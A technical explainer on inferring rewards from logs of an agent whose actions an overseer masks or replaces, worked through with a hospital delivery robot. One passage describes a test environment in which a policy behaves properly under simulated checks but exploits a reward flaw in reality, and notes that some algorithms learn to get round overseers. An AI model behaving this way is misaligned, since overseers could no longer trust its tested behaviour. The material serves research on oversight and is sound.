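# Inferring and designing rewards when an overseer has changed the agent's actions

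## What it means to infer a reward from overseen behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) methods infer a reward function that explains an agent's behaviour. A reward function gives states and actions a numerical score, and the methods treat the agent as pursuing a high long-run total of that score. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists uses ranging from predicting taxi routes to helicopter aerobatics, where researchers inferred an expert operator's preferences over 24 features and then trained a remote-controlled helicopter on the result. These methods assume that the recorded actions are the agent's own. That assumption fails when an overseer, either a person or a program, can block, replace or stop the agent's actions before they take effect. It is a separate and harder problem to work out what such a record still reveals about the agent's reward,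 the overseer's reward, and the reward that somebody originally intended.

Suppose a hospital delivery robot at a corridor junction can wait for the way ahead to clear (a), take a detour (b) or cut through a ward (c). A supervisor often changes c to b. The hospital's log of the robot's movements shows many detours and very few trips through the ward. A robot that chose the ward nearly every time could have produced exactly this log if the supervisor intervened often enough. The ordinary reading of the log, that the robot's reward function favours detours and scores the ward badly, may therefore be wrong.

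The agent is the robot, the overseer is the person or program that can change its actions, and the designer is the person who reads the log and wants to infer or write a reward function. The agent's policy selects a proposed action, and the executed action is the one that takes effect. An override is one occasion on which the overseer makes the executed action differ from the proposed action.

### The problem without an overseer

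The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) for reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and the best policy has the highest expected discounted total reward, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted total from taking a in s and then following the policy. So the value of cutting through the ward includes whatever the robot gains later by arriving early.

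*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) quotes the definition of IRL that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave in 2000: given measurements of an actor's behaviour over time, determine the reward function being optimised. Taken strictly, this requires behaviour that is optimal, and hardly any real behaviour is. A common relaxation is the Boltzmann agent, which chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

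π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ), with the sum over all actions a′ available in s.

The number σ is the noise scale. As it shrinks towards zero the agent settles on its best action, and as it grows the choices approach a uniform lottery. The action values of such an agent satisfy a "soft" version of the usual recursion, Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)], where V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/σ) stands in for the value of the best action. What makes the model convenient for inference is its log-odds. Divide the probabilities of two actions, take the logarithm, and the sum in the denominator drops out:

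log [π(a | s) / π(a′ | s)] = [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)] / σ.

Observed frequencies therefore give differences in action value directly, in units of σ. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces the same formula through econometrics. Economists explain the apparent randomness by assuming that the person always takes the best option, but that the observer cannot see everything that makes it best. Machine-learning researchers more often assume that the agent values randomness for its own sake, which they represent with an entropy bonus. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) proves that the two accounts, suitably normalised, imply the same distribution of states and actions, so logged behaviour cannot distinguish them. An overseer adds a third kind of randomness, which neither account includes.

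Even without an overseer, behaviour does not determine a reward. Amin and Singh (2016) sort the causes into three kinds in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. First, a constant reward makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour. Second, adding a constant to a reward function, or multiplying it by a positive number, leaves the optimal policies unchanged; rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four states give the same incentives as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. Third, a single environment may give the agent no occasion to reveal which of two genuinely different rewards it has. For a reward that depends only on the state, Ng and Russell showed that a policy π is optimal exactly when (P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a, where P_π and P_a are the matrices of transition probabilities under the policy and under a. These inequalities require that no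 switch to another action raises the agent's value, and the constant reward R = 0 always satisfies them.

The Boltzmann model removes some of this. An agent with a constant reward would choose uniformly at random, so a robot that visibly favours one corridor does not have a constant reward. Rescaling survives only if the designer does not know σ, because multiplying R and σ by the same number leaves every probability unchanged. What the model cannot remove is potential-based shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and define

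R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)],

where the expectation runs over the next state s′ given s and a. Under R′ every action value in state s rises by Φ(s). All the actions in that state rise by the same amount, the log-odds do not move, and the policy is identical.

In the robot example, let Φ be 1 at the junction and 0 everywhere else. The detour and the ward route both leave the junction, so their immediate rewards go up by 1. Waiting keeps the robot at the junction, so its immediate reward goes up by only 1 − γ. This difference never affects the robot's choices, because a robot that waits is still at the junction, where every option has become better by 1. After discounting, this adds γ to the value of waiting, which makes up the difference exactly. Somebody comparing the two reward tables would wrongly conclude that the second robot has an extra aversion to standing still. Choices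 therefore don't reveal immediate rewards, or even their order at a single junction.

Shaping is also essentially the only ambiguity that remains. If the dynamics, the discount factor and the noise model are known, two reward functions yield the same Boltzmann policy if and only if they differ by a shaping term. Kang credits this result to the econometricians Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar (2002), with a later version for IRL by Cao and colleagues. Counting the free numbers makes it plausible. With |S| states and |A| actions, a reward function has |S| × |A| entries, but a policy has only |S| × (|A| − 1) free numbers because the probabilities in each state must sum to one. The difference is |S|, which is the number of values Φ has.

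Econometricians resolve this ambiguity by fixing the reward of one "anchor" action in every state, for instance by setting the reward of waiting to zero. Kang calls this a normalisation and not a restriction, while Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair, depending on how the designer uses the inferred reward. As long as the dynamics stay fixed, a wrong anchor does no harm, because the inferred reward reproduces the behaviour perfectly. But if the transition probabilities change, rewards that had been equivalent start to make different actions optimal. This matters because a designer who studies a supervised robot usually has such a change in mind, for example running the robot in another building or without the supervisor.

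### When executed actions differ from proposed ones

Arora and Doshi's formal statement of IRL assumes that the expert acts on an underlying policy and that the learner observes the expert's trajectories perfectly. Oversight breaks only the first assumption. The hospital's log, for example, may be accurate to the centimetre and still reflect the decisions of two parties.

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, supply a model for this. Their modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) is an MDP with one extra component, a rule P_A(a | π, s) that gives the probability that action a takes effect in state s when the agent's policy is π. Call it the modification rule. An ordinary MDP is the special case P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s). The probabilities of executed actions that result,

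π_exec(a | s) = P_A(a | π, s),

form what Langlois and Everitt call the empirical policy, as against the "virtual" policy π. A plainer name for it is the executed policy. A log of movements, however long, estimates π_exec. IRL needs π.

The designer cannot detect the difference by checking how well a reward function fits. Rawat and Rust point out that the trivial reward function R(s, a) = log π(a | s) fits any observed Boltzmann policy perfectly (with noise scale σ, multiply by σ). The same holds when π is replaced by π_exec. If π_exec gives every action positive probability, the exponentials of the action values sum to one in each state, V is zero everywhere, and the soft recursion holds exactly. So there is a reward function that explains the joint behaviour of the robot and its supervisor as if they were one agent, though possibly no one has that reward function.

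Oversight takes several forms, and the modification rule covers them all. The simplest is masking. The overseer fixes a set of permitted actions in each state, and the rule is

P_A(a | π, s) = π(a | s) / Z(s) if a is permitted, and 0 otherwise,

where Z(s) is the total probability that the policy gives to permitted actions. Engineers often build the mask into the agent's input. The software in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) wraps the training environment so that the agent receives a yes-or-no mask over its actions at every step. (A "shield", in this literature, is a module that keeps unsafe actions from taking effect.) *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) distinguishes a pre-shield, which filters the options before the agent decides, from a post-shield, which filters the decision afterwards. The distinction matters to anyone reading a log. A robot behind a pre-shield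 that rules out the ward never proposes c in the first place. Its log contains no override, and yet the oversight has shaped every entry.

A post-shield replaces the agent's proposed action, so when the agent proposes c, the overseer executes b, either always or with some probability. Where actions are continuous, like a steering angle, the shield may project the proposed value onto the safe range, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) defines the least restrictive filter possible, which intervenes if and only if the proposed action would immediately take the system out of the largest set of states in which some choice of actions can keep it safe. The paper then treats the filter as part of the environment. If the filter turns proposal a into φ(s, a), one can describe an environment with no overseer, in which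 a has the transitions and reward of φ(s, a). This description is valid, but "reward" in it means the reward of the action the filter outputs, which may not be what the designer meant by the word.

An emergency stop replaces the agent's action with one fixed action, often for some time. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026) applies the MAMDP to drones whose steering a remote pilot or an onboard safety system can take over for a bounded interval. When the interval ends, the policy resumes from wherever the override left the aircraft, and its memory contains observations from manoeuvres it did not select. In the paper's simulations, collisions became more likely after control returned to the policy. This finding is about flight safety, but it also matters for inference, because deleting the overridden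 steps from a log does not leave a sample of what the agent would have done alone.

In the last form, the overseer can react to what the agent would do elsewhere, because P_A takes the whole policy π as an argument and not just the selected action. In Langlois and Everitt's Simulation-Oversight environment, an agent chooses to do a task either in a simulation or in reality, and can either complete it properly or exploit a flaw in the reward function. Completing the task properly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. If the agent enters reality, the supervisor runs its policy in the simulation, and if the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor replaces the real action with an abort that gives a reward of −3. Langlois and Everitt also mention a supervisor who inspects a neural network's hidden activations and lets the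 agent proceed only if satisfied. Such rules are hard to treat as part of the environment, because the effect of an action depends on how the policy behaves in states that the agent may never visit.

Modification rules can also describe changes that aren't oversight, such as those caused by worn actuators, exploration noise or a policy that engineers have compressed to fit small hardware. Conrad and colleagues add lost radio links and malicious interference. On its own, a gap between proposed and executed actions is therefore weak evidence that anyone changed them on purpose.

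### Three rewards that "the intended reward" can mean

Once an overseer is involved, the question "What reward was intended here?" has at least three answers: the reward the agent pursues, the reward the overseer enforces, and the reward the designer wants.

Suppose that after training, the robot's reward function scores only fast delivery. Whenever the corridor is blocked, the ward has the highest value, so the robot proposes c. The supervisor works for the ward and changes c to b when patients are resting. The supervisor is responsible for complaints from the ward but not for delivery times. The designer wants medicines to arrive in good time without disturbing anyone more than the urgency of the medicines justifies.

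On a quiet afternoon, the robot's proposal, the supervisor's choice and the designer's preference may all be the same action. But suppose the robot has to take a bag of blood to an operating theatre. It proposes c, which the designer would also have chosen despite the resting patients, but the supervisor executes b. An hour later the robot is carrying clean linen, there is no hurry, and visitors with wheelchairs have crowded the detour. The robot proposes c again and the supervisor changes it to b again, but the designer would have had the robot wait. The log records b both times, although the robot and the designer agreed on c in the first case and all three favoured different actions in the second. In that second case, the robot carried out the choice of the supervisor, who knew least about the delivery.

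Simulation-Oversight shows the same separation. Its reward function gives 3 for exploiting the flaw in reality and 2 for doing the job, so an agent that pursues this reward well does something the designer did not want. A proxy reward is the reward function a designer has written down, as distinct from the one intended, and this one is a bad proxy. The supervisor's test is a second proxy. It penalises exploitation that shows up in simulation, so a policy that behaves properly when simulated and exploits in reality passes every time and receives the full 3. Even perfectly inferring the supervisor's standard would therefore not recover the designer's standard.

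The three rewards also attach to different variables. *Discovering Agents* (2022) proposes a causal test for whether a variable is an agent's decision. The rule that sets the variable must adapt to changes elsewhere in the system, and must stop adapting once the variable no longer affects anything downstream. Its example is a mouse that changes its route when the experimenter moves the cheese. In the hospital, the test would identify the robot's proposal as the robot's decision, provided that the robot's rule for proposing changes when delivery deadlines do. The supervisor decides whether to let a proposal stand. The executed action depends on both the proposal and the supervisor's decision, and is usually the only one of the three that gets recorded. A stored log is not enough to run the test, which requires experiments on the rules themselves.

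### Four kinds of record

How much a designer can infer depends heavily on what the log contains. Four cases cover most systems.

1. Executed actions only. The entry reads "junction, b", and nothing distinguishes a detour that the robot proposed from one that the supervisor imposed.
2. Executed actions with a flag for overrides. *ReIL* (2022), a method for learning from a supervisor's corrections, writes the executed action as (1 − f) times the agent's action plus f times the supervisor's, with f equal to 1 when the supervisor has taken over and 0 otherwise.
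3. Proposed and executed actions side by side: "c proposed, b executed".
4. Any of these together with the information that the overseer had and the agent lacked.

The second record gives limited information about what the robot would have done. A flagged b means that the robot proposed one of its two other options, but the flag does not show whether that was waiting or entering the ward. In some systems, a flag does not even mean that the agent proposed something different. A takeover flag like the one in *ReIL* marks who was in control, and a supervisor in control may well pick what the agent would have picked. The unflagged entries are a selected sample too. In *ReIL* the supervisor steps in whenever the agent's action falls outside a set of acceptable state-action pairs, so the unflagged entries include only actions the supervisor could accept.

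The third record gives the designer the agent's own choices. A system that modifies actions during learning often has this information already. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* advises that the component that estimates action values should learn from the executed action and not only from the unsafe proposal, so a programmer who follows this advice has to keep the two separate. The system may not store the proposals afterwards, though. Under a pre-shield, recording proposals separately would add nothing, because the proposed and executed actions are always the same. The list of actions that the shield permitted is worth storing instead.

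Conrad and colleagues give concrete cases of the fourth record. An onboard collision-avoidance system may detect a hazard that is missing from the networked data used by a ground-based policy, and a remote pilot may know of airspace constraints or other operators' plans. The hospital supervisor may be looking at a camera feed of the ward. Without that feed, a designer could not tell whether an entry of "c proposed, b executed" came from an emergency at a bedside or from the supervisor's habit. The third and fourth records can also reveal different things. From a log of executed actions plus the camera feed, a designer might learn a fair amount about what the supervisor cares about but very little about the robot. With a log of proposals but no feed, roughly the reverse would be true.

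Langlois and Everitt built the MAMDP to study the policies that learning algorithms produce under a given reward function and modification rule. Some algorithms ignore the overseer, and others learn to get round it. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) likewise presents the framework as a way to analyse the assumptions built into standard algorithms about their environment and how they adapt to interruption. Neither work infers a reward from the executed actions. That requires working in the opposite direction, in two stages. The first infers the agent's proposed actions from the executed ones, which takes some knowledge of the modification rule. The second infers a reward from those proposals by ordinary IRL, shaping ambiguity included, and its accuracy is limited by that of the recovered proposals.

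## Recovering the agent's proposals from its executed actions

Take one state, the corridor junction, and suppose that what the overseer does with a proposal depends only on which action it is. The modification rule then reduces to a matrix K, whose entry K(i, j) is the probability that action i takes effect when the agent proposes action j. Every column of K sums to one, because each proposal leads to some executed action. The executed probabilities are

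π_exec(i) = Σⱼ K(i, j) π(j), or in matrix form π_exec = Kπ.

Getting from the log back to π means undoing K.

Suppose the hospital robot proposes to wait (a) with probability 0.2, to take the detour (b) with probability 0.1 and to cut through the ward (c) with probability 0.7. The supervisor changes c to b nine times in ten and leaves everything else alone. (These numbers, and the ones worked out from them below, are an illustration and come from no experiment.) K is then:

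| | a proposed | b proposed | c proposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| a executed | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| b executed | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| c executed | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |

The executed shares are 0.2 for waiting, 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.73 for the detour and 0.07 for the ward. A designer who mistakes these for the robot's own choices computes the log-odds of the detour over the ward as log(0.73/0.07) = +2.34, and concludes that the robot values the detour above the ward by 2.34 units of the noise scale σ. The log-odds from the robot's proposals are log(0.1/0.7) = −1.95, so the robot actually values the ward above the detour by 1.95 units.

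A matrix cannot express every modification rule. It cannot represent the supervisor in Langlois and Everitt's Simulation-Oversight environment, because that supervisor reacts to the policy's behaviour in another state. It also cannot express rules, such as masking, under which what happens to a proposed action depends on how probable that proposal was.

### Undoing a known rule

If the designer knows K, they can calculate what the robot proposed from what it executed. The robot enters the ward only when it proposes c and the supervisor allows it, so the proposed share of c is 0.07/0.1 = 0.70. The supervisor therefore changed c to b in 0.63 of all proposals. Detours make up 0.73 of the executed actions, so the robot itself proposed the remaining 0.10.

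This works for any K with full column rank, meaning that no column is a weighted combination of the others. If two sets of proposals π and π′ produced the same executed shares, then K(π − π′) = 0, so π = π′ by full column rank. Without full column rank, some nonzero v has Kv = 0, and its entries sum to zero because each column of K sums to one. The designer could add a small multiple of v to any π that gives every action positive probability and get a different set of proposals that produces exactly the same log.

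Machine-learning researchers use the same algebra for mislabelled training data, where a matrix of error probabilities relates true labels to observed ones. *Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) calls such a process reconstructible if its matrix K has a left inverse, a matrix R with RK = I, which is equivalent to K having full column rank. *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* (2021) adds that this requires at least as many observed categories as true ones. That condition is not sufficient. If the robot's supervisor *always* replaces c with b, the log still has three possible entries, but the columns for b and c are identical. The executed shares are then 0.2, 0.8 and 0, and any split of the 0.8 between proposals b and c fits them.

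The designer can still learn something about the robot's values. At least one of b and c must have a share of 0.4 or more, so the robot values at least one of them above waiting by at least log(0.4/0.2) = 0.69 units of σ, though the designer cannot tell which one.

The overseer's intervention rate is a poor guide to how much can be learned from the log about the agent's proposals. Proposals are recoverable when different proposals lead to distinguishable patterns of executed actions. *Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* includes an example of label noise in which the matrix relating true labels to observed ones has no inverse at an error rate of two thirds, because the observed labels are then independent of the true ones. Similarly, suppose a robot has three possible actions and a supervisor replaces two thirds of all its proposals, choosing between the other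 two actions by coin flip. Each action then has a one-in-three chance of being executed, whatever the robot proposed. But if the supervisor replaced every proposal this way, anyone who knew the rule could recover the proposed shares exactly. Each action's executed share would be half of one minus its proposed share, so proposed shares of (0.2, 0.1, 0.7) would produce executed shares of (0.4, 0.45, 0.15).

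### When the designer does not know the rate

Usually nobody has written down how often the supervisor steps in. Suppose the designer knows only that the supervisor sometimes changes c to b and never changes anything else. Call the unknown rate r. The executed share of c is (1 − r) times its proposed share, and b and c together still make up 0.8. So the proposed share of c lies somewhere between 0.07, if the supervisor never intervened, and 0.80, if the robot never proposed the detour at all. Each assumed rate yields its own account of the robot:

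| Assumed rate r | Proposed share of c | Proposed share of b | Log-odds of b over c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.07 | 0.73 | +2.34 |
| 50% | 0.14 | 0.66 | +1.55 |
| 80% | 0.35 | 0.45 | +0.25 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.10 | −1.95 |
| 91.25% | 0.80 | 0 | −∞ |

All five rows fit the log perfectly. A designer who believed the rate was 80% when it was really 90% would invert the matrix correctly and still get the order of b and c wrong. But the designer doesn't need the exact rate to get the order right. The two shares are equal at 82.5%, so a designer who knew only that the supervisor stops more than five in six ward trips would know that the robot prefers the ward.

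Research on label noise has the same problem. *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points* (2021) notes that the noise matrix is generally not identifiable without further assumptions, because one can split it into two factors and move one into the description of the true labels. *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization* (2021) gives the extreme case, in which the model predicts the noisy labels themselves and the noise matrix is the identity. This case is the top row of the table above, and ordinary IRL assumes it.

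Two remedies from that literature work poorly here. One, used in *Provably End-to-end Label-Noise Learning without Anchor Points*, is to assume that the matrix is diagonally dominant. Roughly, this means that a true label is more likely to stay the same than to change into any other label. The assumption is reasonable for careless annotators, but it fails for a supervisor whose job is to keep the robot out of the ward, because only one in ten ward proposals is executed unchanged.

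The other remedy, from *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, is to choose the "cleanest" explanation, the one in which the inferred true categories are least blurred together. At a single junction this would select the bottom row of the table, where the robot never proposes the detour, and would overstate the share of c by 0.10. The method does better with several states. Suppose that at a second junction the executed shares are 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. Even if the robot proposed no detours there, the supervisor can have stopped at most 90% of its ward trips. If the rate is the same at both junctions, the proposed share of c at the first is at most 0.07/0.1 = 0.70, which is the true value here. The bound is exact only because the robot proposed no detours at the second junction, which the designer cannot confirm from the log. A common rate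 is also a strong assumption for a supervisor who intervenes when patients are resting, since patients may rest more on one corridor than on another.

### What an override flag adds

Flagging each override splits the executed detours into two categories. The robot's log now contains 20% waiting, 10% unflagged detours, 63% flagged detours and 7% ward trips. If the supervisor overrides only c, every flagged detour was a proposal to enter the ward, so the share of c among the proposals is 0.63 + 0.07 = 0.70. The designer doesn't need to know the override rate beforehand and can calculate it as 0.63/0.70 = 90%. The method works even when the supervisor replaces c every time. The flag adds a row to the matrix, so the columns for b and c can no longer be identical.

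With more rows than columns, the left inverse is no longer unique, so a designer who knows the rate can choose among several estimators. They could divide the flagged share by 0.9, divide the executed ward trips by 0.1, or add the two without dividing either. All three give 0.70 in the long run. With limited data, the sum is the most precise and dividing the ward trips by 0.1 is by far the least precise.

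Recovering the proposals this way relies on the supervisor overriding only one action. Suppose the supervisor also sometimes sends the robot on the detour when it had proposed to wait, because a waiting robot blocks the corridor. A flagged detour now means that the robot proposed either a or c. The unflagged detours still fix the share of b at 0.10, but the designer learns only that the shares of a and c add up to 0.90, with c between 0.07 and 0.70.

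*Lower-Bounded Proper Losses for Weakly Supervised Classification* studies partial labels, a related kind of data in which a spurious label may appear beside the true one. The matrix for such data has a left inverse unless the spurious label always appears. Similarly, if the supervisor lets through some of the robot's proposals of a and some of c, at rates the designer knows, the designer can use the surviving entries to separate the two. With a takeover flag, which may also cover detours that the robot itself proposed, even the share of b is uncertain and could be anywhere from 0.10 to 0.73.

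### The cost in data

Identifiability concerns unlimited data. With a finite log, inverting K multiplies the sampling error, and a high override rate makes the multiplier large.

Suppose the log covers 1,000 independent visits to the junction and the designer knows the rate exactly. About 70 of the visits end in the ward. The standard error of the executed share of c is √(0.07 × 0.93/1,000) ≈ 0.008, and dividing by 0.1 raises it to about 0.08. If the log had contained the proposals, the standard error would have been √(0.7 × 0.3/1,000) ≈ 0.014. To match that precision from executed actions alone, the designer would need 31 times as many visits.

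At an override rate of 99%, only about seven visits in 1,000 end in the ward. Each of these counts as a hundred proposals, so one more or one fewer changes the recovered share by 0.10, and the standard error is about 0.26. The recovered share of b would exceed that of c by chance in about one in eight logs, and the designer would then get the order wrong despite using the correct matrix. The recovered share of b would be negative in about a third of logs. A designer can rule out negative shares by constraining the fitted probabilities to lie between 0 and 1, but this does not supply the missing information.

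*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* gives a general way to measure how much harder the problem has become. To estimate the average of a quantity over the true categories, the designer averages a corrected version of it over the observed ones. The measure is the ratio of the largest corrected value to the largest original value, both in absolute value. For example, to count the robot's proposals to take the detour, the designer adds 1 for every executed b and subtracts 9 for every executed c, so the ratio is 9. For the ward, it is 10 at an override rate of 90% and 100 at a rate of 99%. These ratios are worst-case figures. The standard error for the ward at the 90% rate grew by a factor of about 5.6, because large corrections apply only to the few visits that end there.

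The errors matter most for the less common proposal. At the 90% rate, the recovered share of b also has a standard error of about 0.08, but its true value is only 0.10. With waiting held at 0.2, the log-odds of b over c are −3.7 if b's share is one standard error too low and −1.2 if it is one too high. The designer can be confident that the robot prefers the ward, but hardly knows by how much. If the log flags overrides and the supervisor overrides only c, the designer can recover c's share by adding the flagged steps to those where c was executed. The standard error is then 0.014, the same as if the log had contained the proposals.

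### Methods that expect noisy execution

Some IRL methods already allow for a gap between what an expert intends and what happens. In *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gao and Hsu (2022) aim to learn from "the intended, rather than the executed expert actions". They work on continuous control, where an action is a number or a list of numbers, such as motor torques. They infer a cost, which is a reward with the sign reversed. The expert chooses a control u, and the system executes a control v drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean u and covariance Σ. Each step's cost is a learned state cost plus a penalty proportional to uᵀΣ⁻¹u, which discourages large controls.

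The algorithm learns from the states in each demonstration and does not need the expert's controls. It works through the demonstration in short stretches. From the current state, it samples many control sequences and gives more weight to those that pass through states with low estimated cost. It then compares the resulting states with the ones the expert visited, adjusts the cost estimate and moves on a step.

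Xu and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks, adding Gaussian noise to the controls of artificial experts and hiding its covariance from every method. On Hopper, a one-legged jumping robot, a policy trained on the learned cost earned 95% of the expert's return without noise and 96% at the highest noise level. f-IRL, a leading rival, earned 96% and 43%. These percentages are relative to an expert subject to the same noise, which makes some results look better than they are. On Ant, a four-legged walker, the method reached 91% at the highest noise level, but the noise had cut the expert's own return from about 5,759 to 253. When the method learned the cost without noise and then trained a new policy for the noisy system, its return fell from 95% to 67% of the noise-free expert's on Hopper and from 86% to 15% on Ant.

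The method usefully separates intention from execution, but it assumes that the noise is centred on the intended control and has the same distribution whatever the state or the expert's intention. Overrides have neither property. Suppose a robot steers at +1 to enter the ward and −1 to take the detour, and always intends +1 at the junction. If a supervisor reverses the steering nine times in ten, the average executed value is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8. A model that treats executed values as scatter around the intention will place the intention near −0.8, and more data will only narrow the estimate around that wrong value. A larger Σ would not help, because it allows for more scatter without moving the centre. Xu and colleagues concede that additive Gaussian noise "compromises on realism" even as a model of human error, which, unlike an override, is not aimed at preventing what the expert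 intended.

*A Differential Dynamic Programming Framework for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) shows the role of the noise assumption more clearly by comparing two ways of scoring a candidate cost function. (This is Kun Cao, not the Cao behind the shaping result in the previous section.) An open-loop loss measures the squared distance between the recorded trajectory and the one the candidate would produce from the same starting point. A closed-loop loss takes each recorded state as given and compares the recorded control with the one the candidate's feedback rule would prescribe in that state.

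Their example has a position x and a control u, with x₁ = x₀ + u₀ and x₂ = x₁ + u₁. The agent minimises ½(θx₀² + u₀²) + ½(θx₁² + u₁²) + ½x₂², where θ sets the penalty for being away from zero at the first two positions. The optimal controls are u₀ = −[(2θ + 1)/(2θ + 3)]x₀ and u₁ = −½x₁. If disturbances n₁ and n₂ shift the two later positions, minimising the open-loop loss estimates the fraction in the rule for u₀ with an error of −(3n₁ + n₂)/(5x₀). The error averages out over many demonstrations only if the disturbances have mean zero and don't depend on the state. For general nonlinear systems in which the expert corrects for disturbances along the way, Cao and colleagues find that even zero-mean noise biases the open-loop estimate.

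An override is a disturbance with a direction. Let θ be 1 and x₀ be 1, so that the agent proposes u₀ = −0.6, and let an overseer who dislikes abrupt movements always soften this to −0.5. The position becomes 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the agent then proposes −0.25, which the overseer allows. What a designer would infer depends on the loss and on the record:

- From executed controls, both losses give θ = 0.5. An agent with that value and no overseer would have produced exactly this trajectory, so the fit is perfect.
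- From proposed controls, the open-loop loss gives θ ≈ 0.67, because it still tries to match positions that the overseer helped to determine.
- From proposed controls, the closed-loop loss gives θ = 1, the true value.

The closed-loop loss therefore still works when an override has moved the agent somewhere it would not have gone, but not when the log attributes the overseer's control to the agent. The two losses performed very differently in the simulations of Cao and colleagues, where the recorded controls were always the expert's own. For a simulated rocket, the open-loop loss fell during training while the error in the estimated parameters rose, and the closed-loop method later reproduced test trajectories at least ten times more closely than the open-loop method. The closed-loop method too depends on a rank condition, which requires the matrix of derivatives of the closed-loop errors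 with respect to the unknown parameters to have as many independent columns as there are parameters. A quadrotor with nine unknown parameters and four control inputs generally needed three recorded time steps to satisfy this condition.

### From proposals to reward

Once the designer has the proposals, ordinary IRL can begin. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does this in two stages. It first estimates log π(a | s) with any classifier that outputs probabilities. It then fixes the shaping ambiguity, for instance by using waiting as the anchor action, and solves a Bellman equation, which relates the value of an action to the values of what follows. This gives the reward in closed form. In an overseen system, the two stages need different data. The classifier must be trained on the recovered proposals, since training it on the logged actions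 would yield log π_exec. The transition probabilities should be estimated from the executed actions, because those moved the robot.

Both stages are less accurate when an action is rare. The paper's error bound grows as the smallest action probability shrinks, and the paper recommends keeping estimated probabilities away from zero because their logarithms become unstable there. Its experiments also compare the method with DeepPQR, an earlier method that estimates values only from transitions after the anchor action. As the number of possible actions rose from 5 to 40, observations of the anchor action fell from about 6,400 to 800. DeepPQR's mean squared error in the reward rose above 4, while the newer method's stayed below 0.5. This favours waiting as the robot's anchor action, because the supervisor never changes it, whereas executed trips through the ward are scarce.

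The remaining difficulty lies in the expected later gains that every action value includes. At the junction, Q(c) exceeds Q(b) by 1.95 units of σ. Suppose that, if the robot expects to make its own choices from then on, the discounted later value is 3 units after the ward and 1 after the detour. Subtracting the difference of 2 leaves an immediate reward for the ward that is 0.05 *below* that for the detour. Now suppose instead that the robot expects the supervisor to keep interfering further along, so that the later values are 1.2 and 1. The same proposals then imply an immediate reward for the ward that is 1.75 *above* that for the detour. (Both calculations use the same normalisation and assume that the robot expects its present proposal to take effect.)

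*Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) studies the equivalent problem in people who have mistaken beliefs about how a system responds. They act nearly optimally for the system they imagine but poorly in the real one. Standard IRL assumes the two systems are the same, so it learns incorrect rewards from their behaviour. The paper instead infers the imagined dynamics from behaviour, then runs IRL with those in place of the real ones. For an overseen agent, the imagined dynamics include how often it expects the overseer to step in later, which even a complete record of its proposals does not directly show.

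## Blocked actions mistaken for disliked actions

A hospital can keep its robot out of the ward in two ways. The supervisor can wait until the robot proposes a ward trip and turn it into a detour, which is replacement. Or staff can lock the ward door and leave the robot to choose between waiting and the detour, which is masking. Neither log contains a ward trip, but the other visits divide differently. The robot from the earlier example would produce these shares (the hospital figures in this section are again illustrations):

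| | Wait (a) | Detour (b) | Ward (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No overseer | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Supervisor replaces every c with b | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Ward door locked | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

Under replacement, the log records every blocked ward trip as a detour. The log-odds of waiting over the detour fall from +0.69 to −1.39, so a designer who takes the log at face value ranks these two permitted actions in the wrong order. Under masking, the robot chooses between the two itself, and the ratio of waits to detours stays at two to one. The masked log therefore reliably shows how the robot ranks waiting and the detour, but it gives no information about how the robot ranks the ward.

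### Choosing among what is left

For a Boltzmann agent, masking amounts to dropping the blocked actions from the sum in the denominator:

π_mask(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ), with the sum over permitted actions a′ only.

The denominator still cancels from the log-odds of two permitted actions, which remain [Q(s, a) − Q(s, b)]/σ. The value of the ward, Q(s, c), no longer appears anywhere. However long the log is, a robot that would always choose the ward if it could is exactly as likely to produce it as a robot that would never choose the ward.

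The cancellation assumes that the mask doesn't change the values of the permitted actions. Waiting brings the robot back to the same locked door, so a robot that expects the door to stay locked has less reason to wait, and an agent trained through a safety filter may have learned to expect this. The cancellation also relies on a property of the Boltzmann formula that economists call the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing one option raises the probabilities of all the others by the same factor. Real choosers often switch to the nearest substitute instead. A robot that first decides to keep moving and then picks a route would take the detour nearly every time it found the door locked, and its log would look much like the one from replacement.

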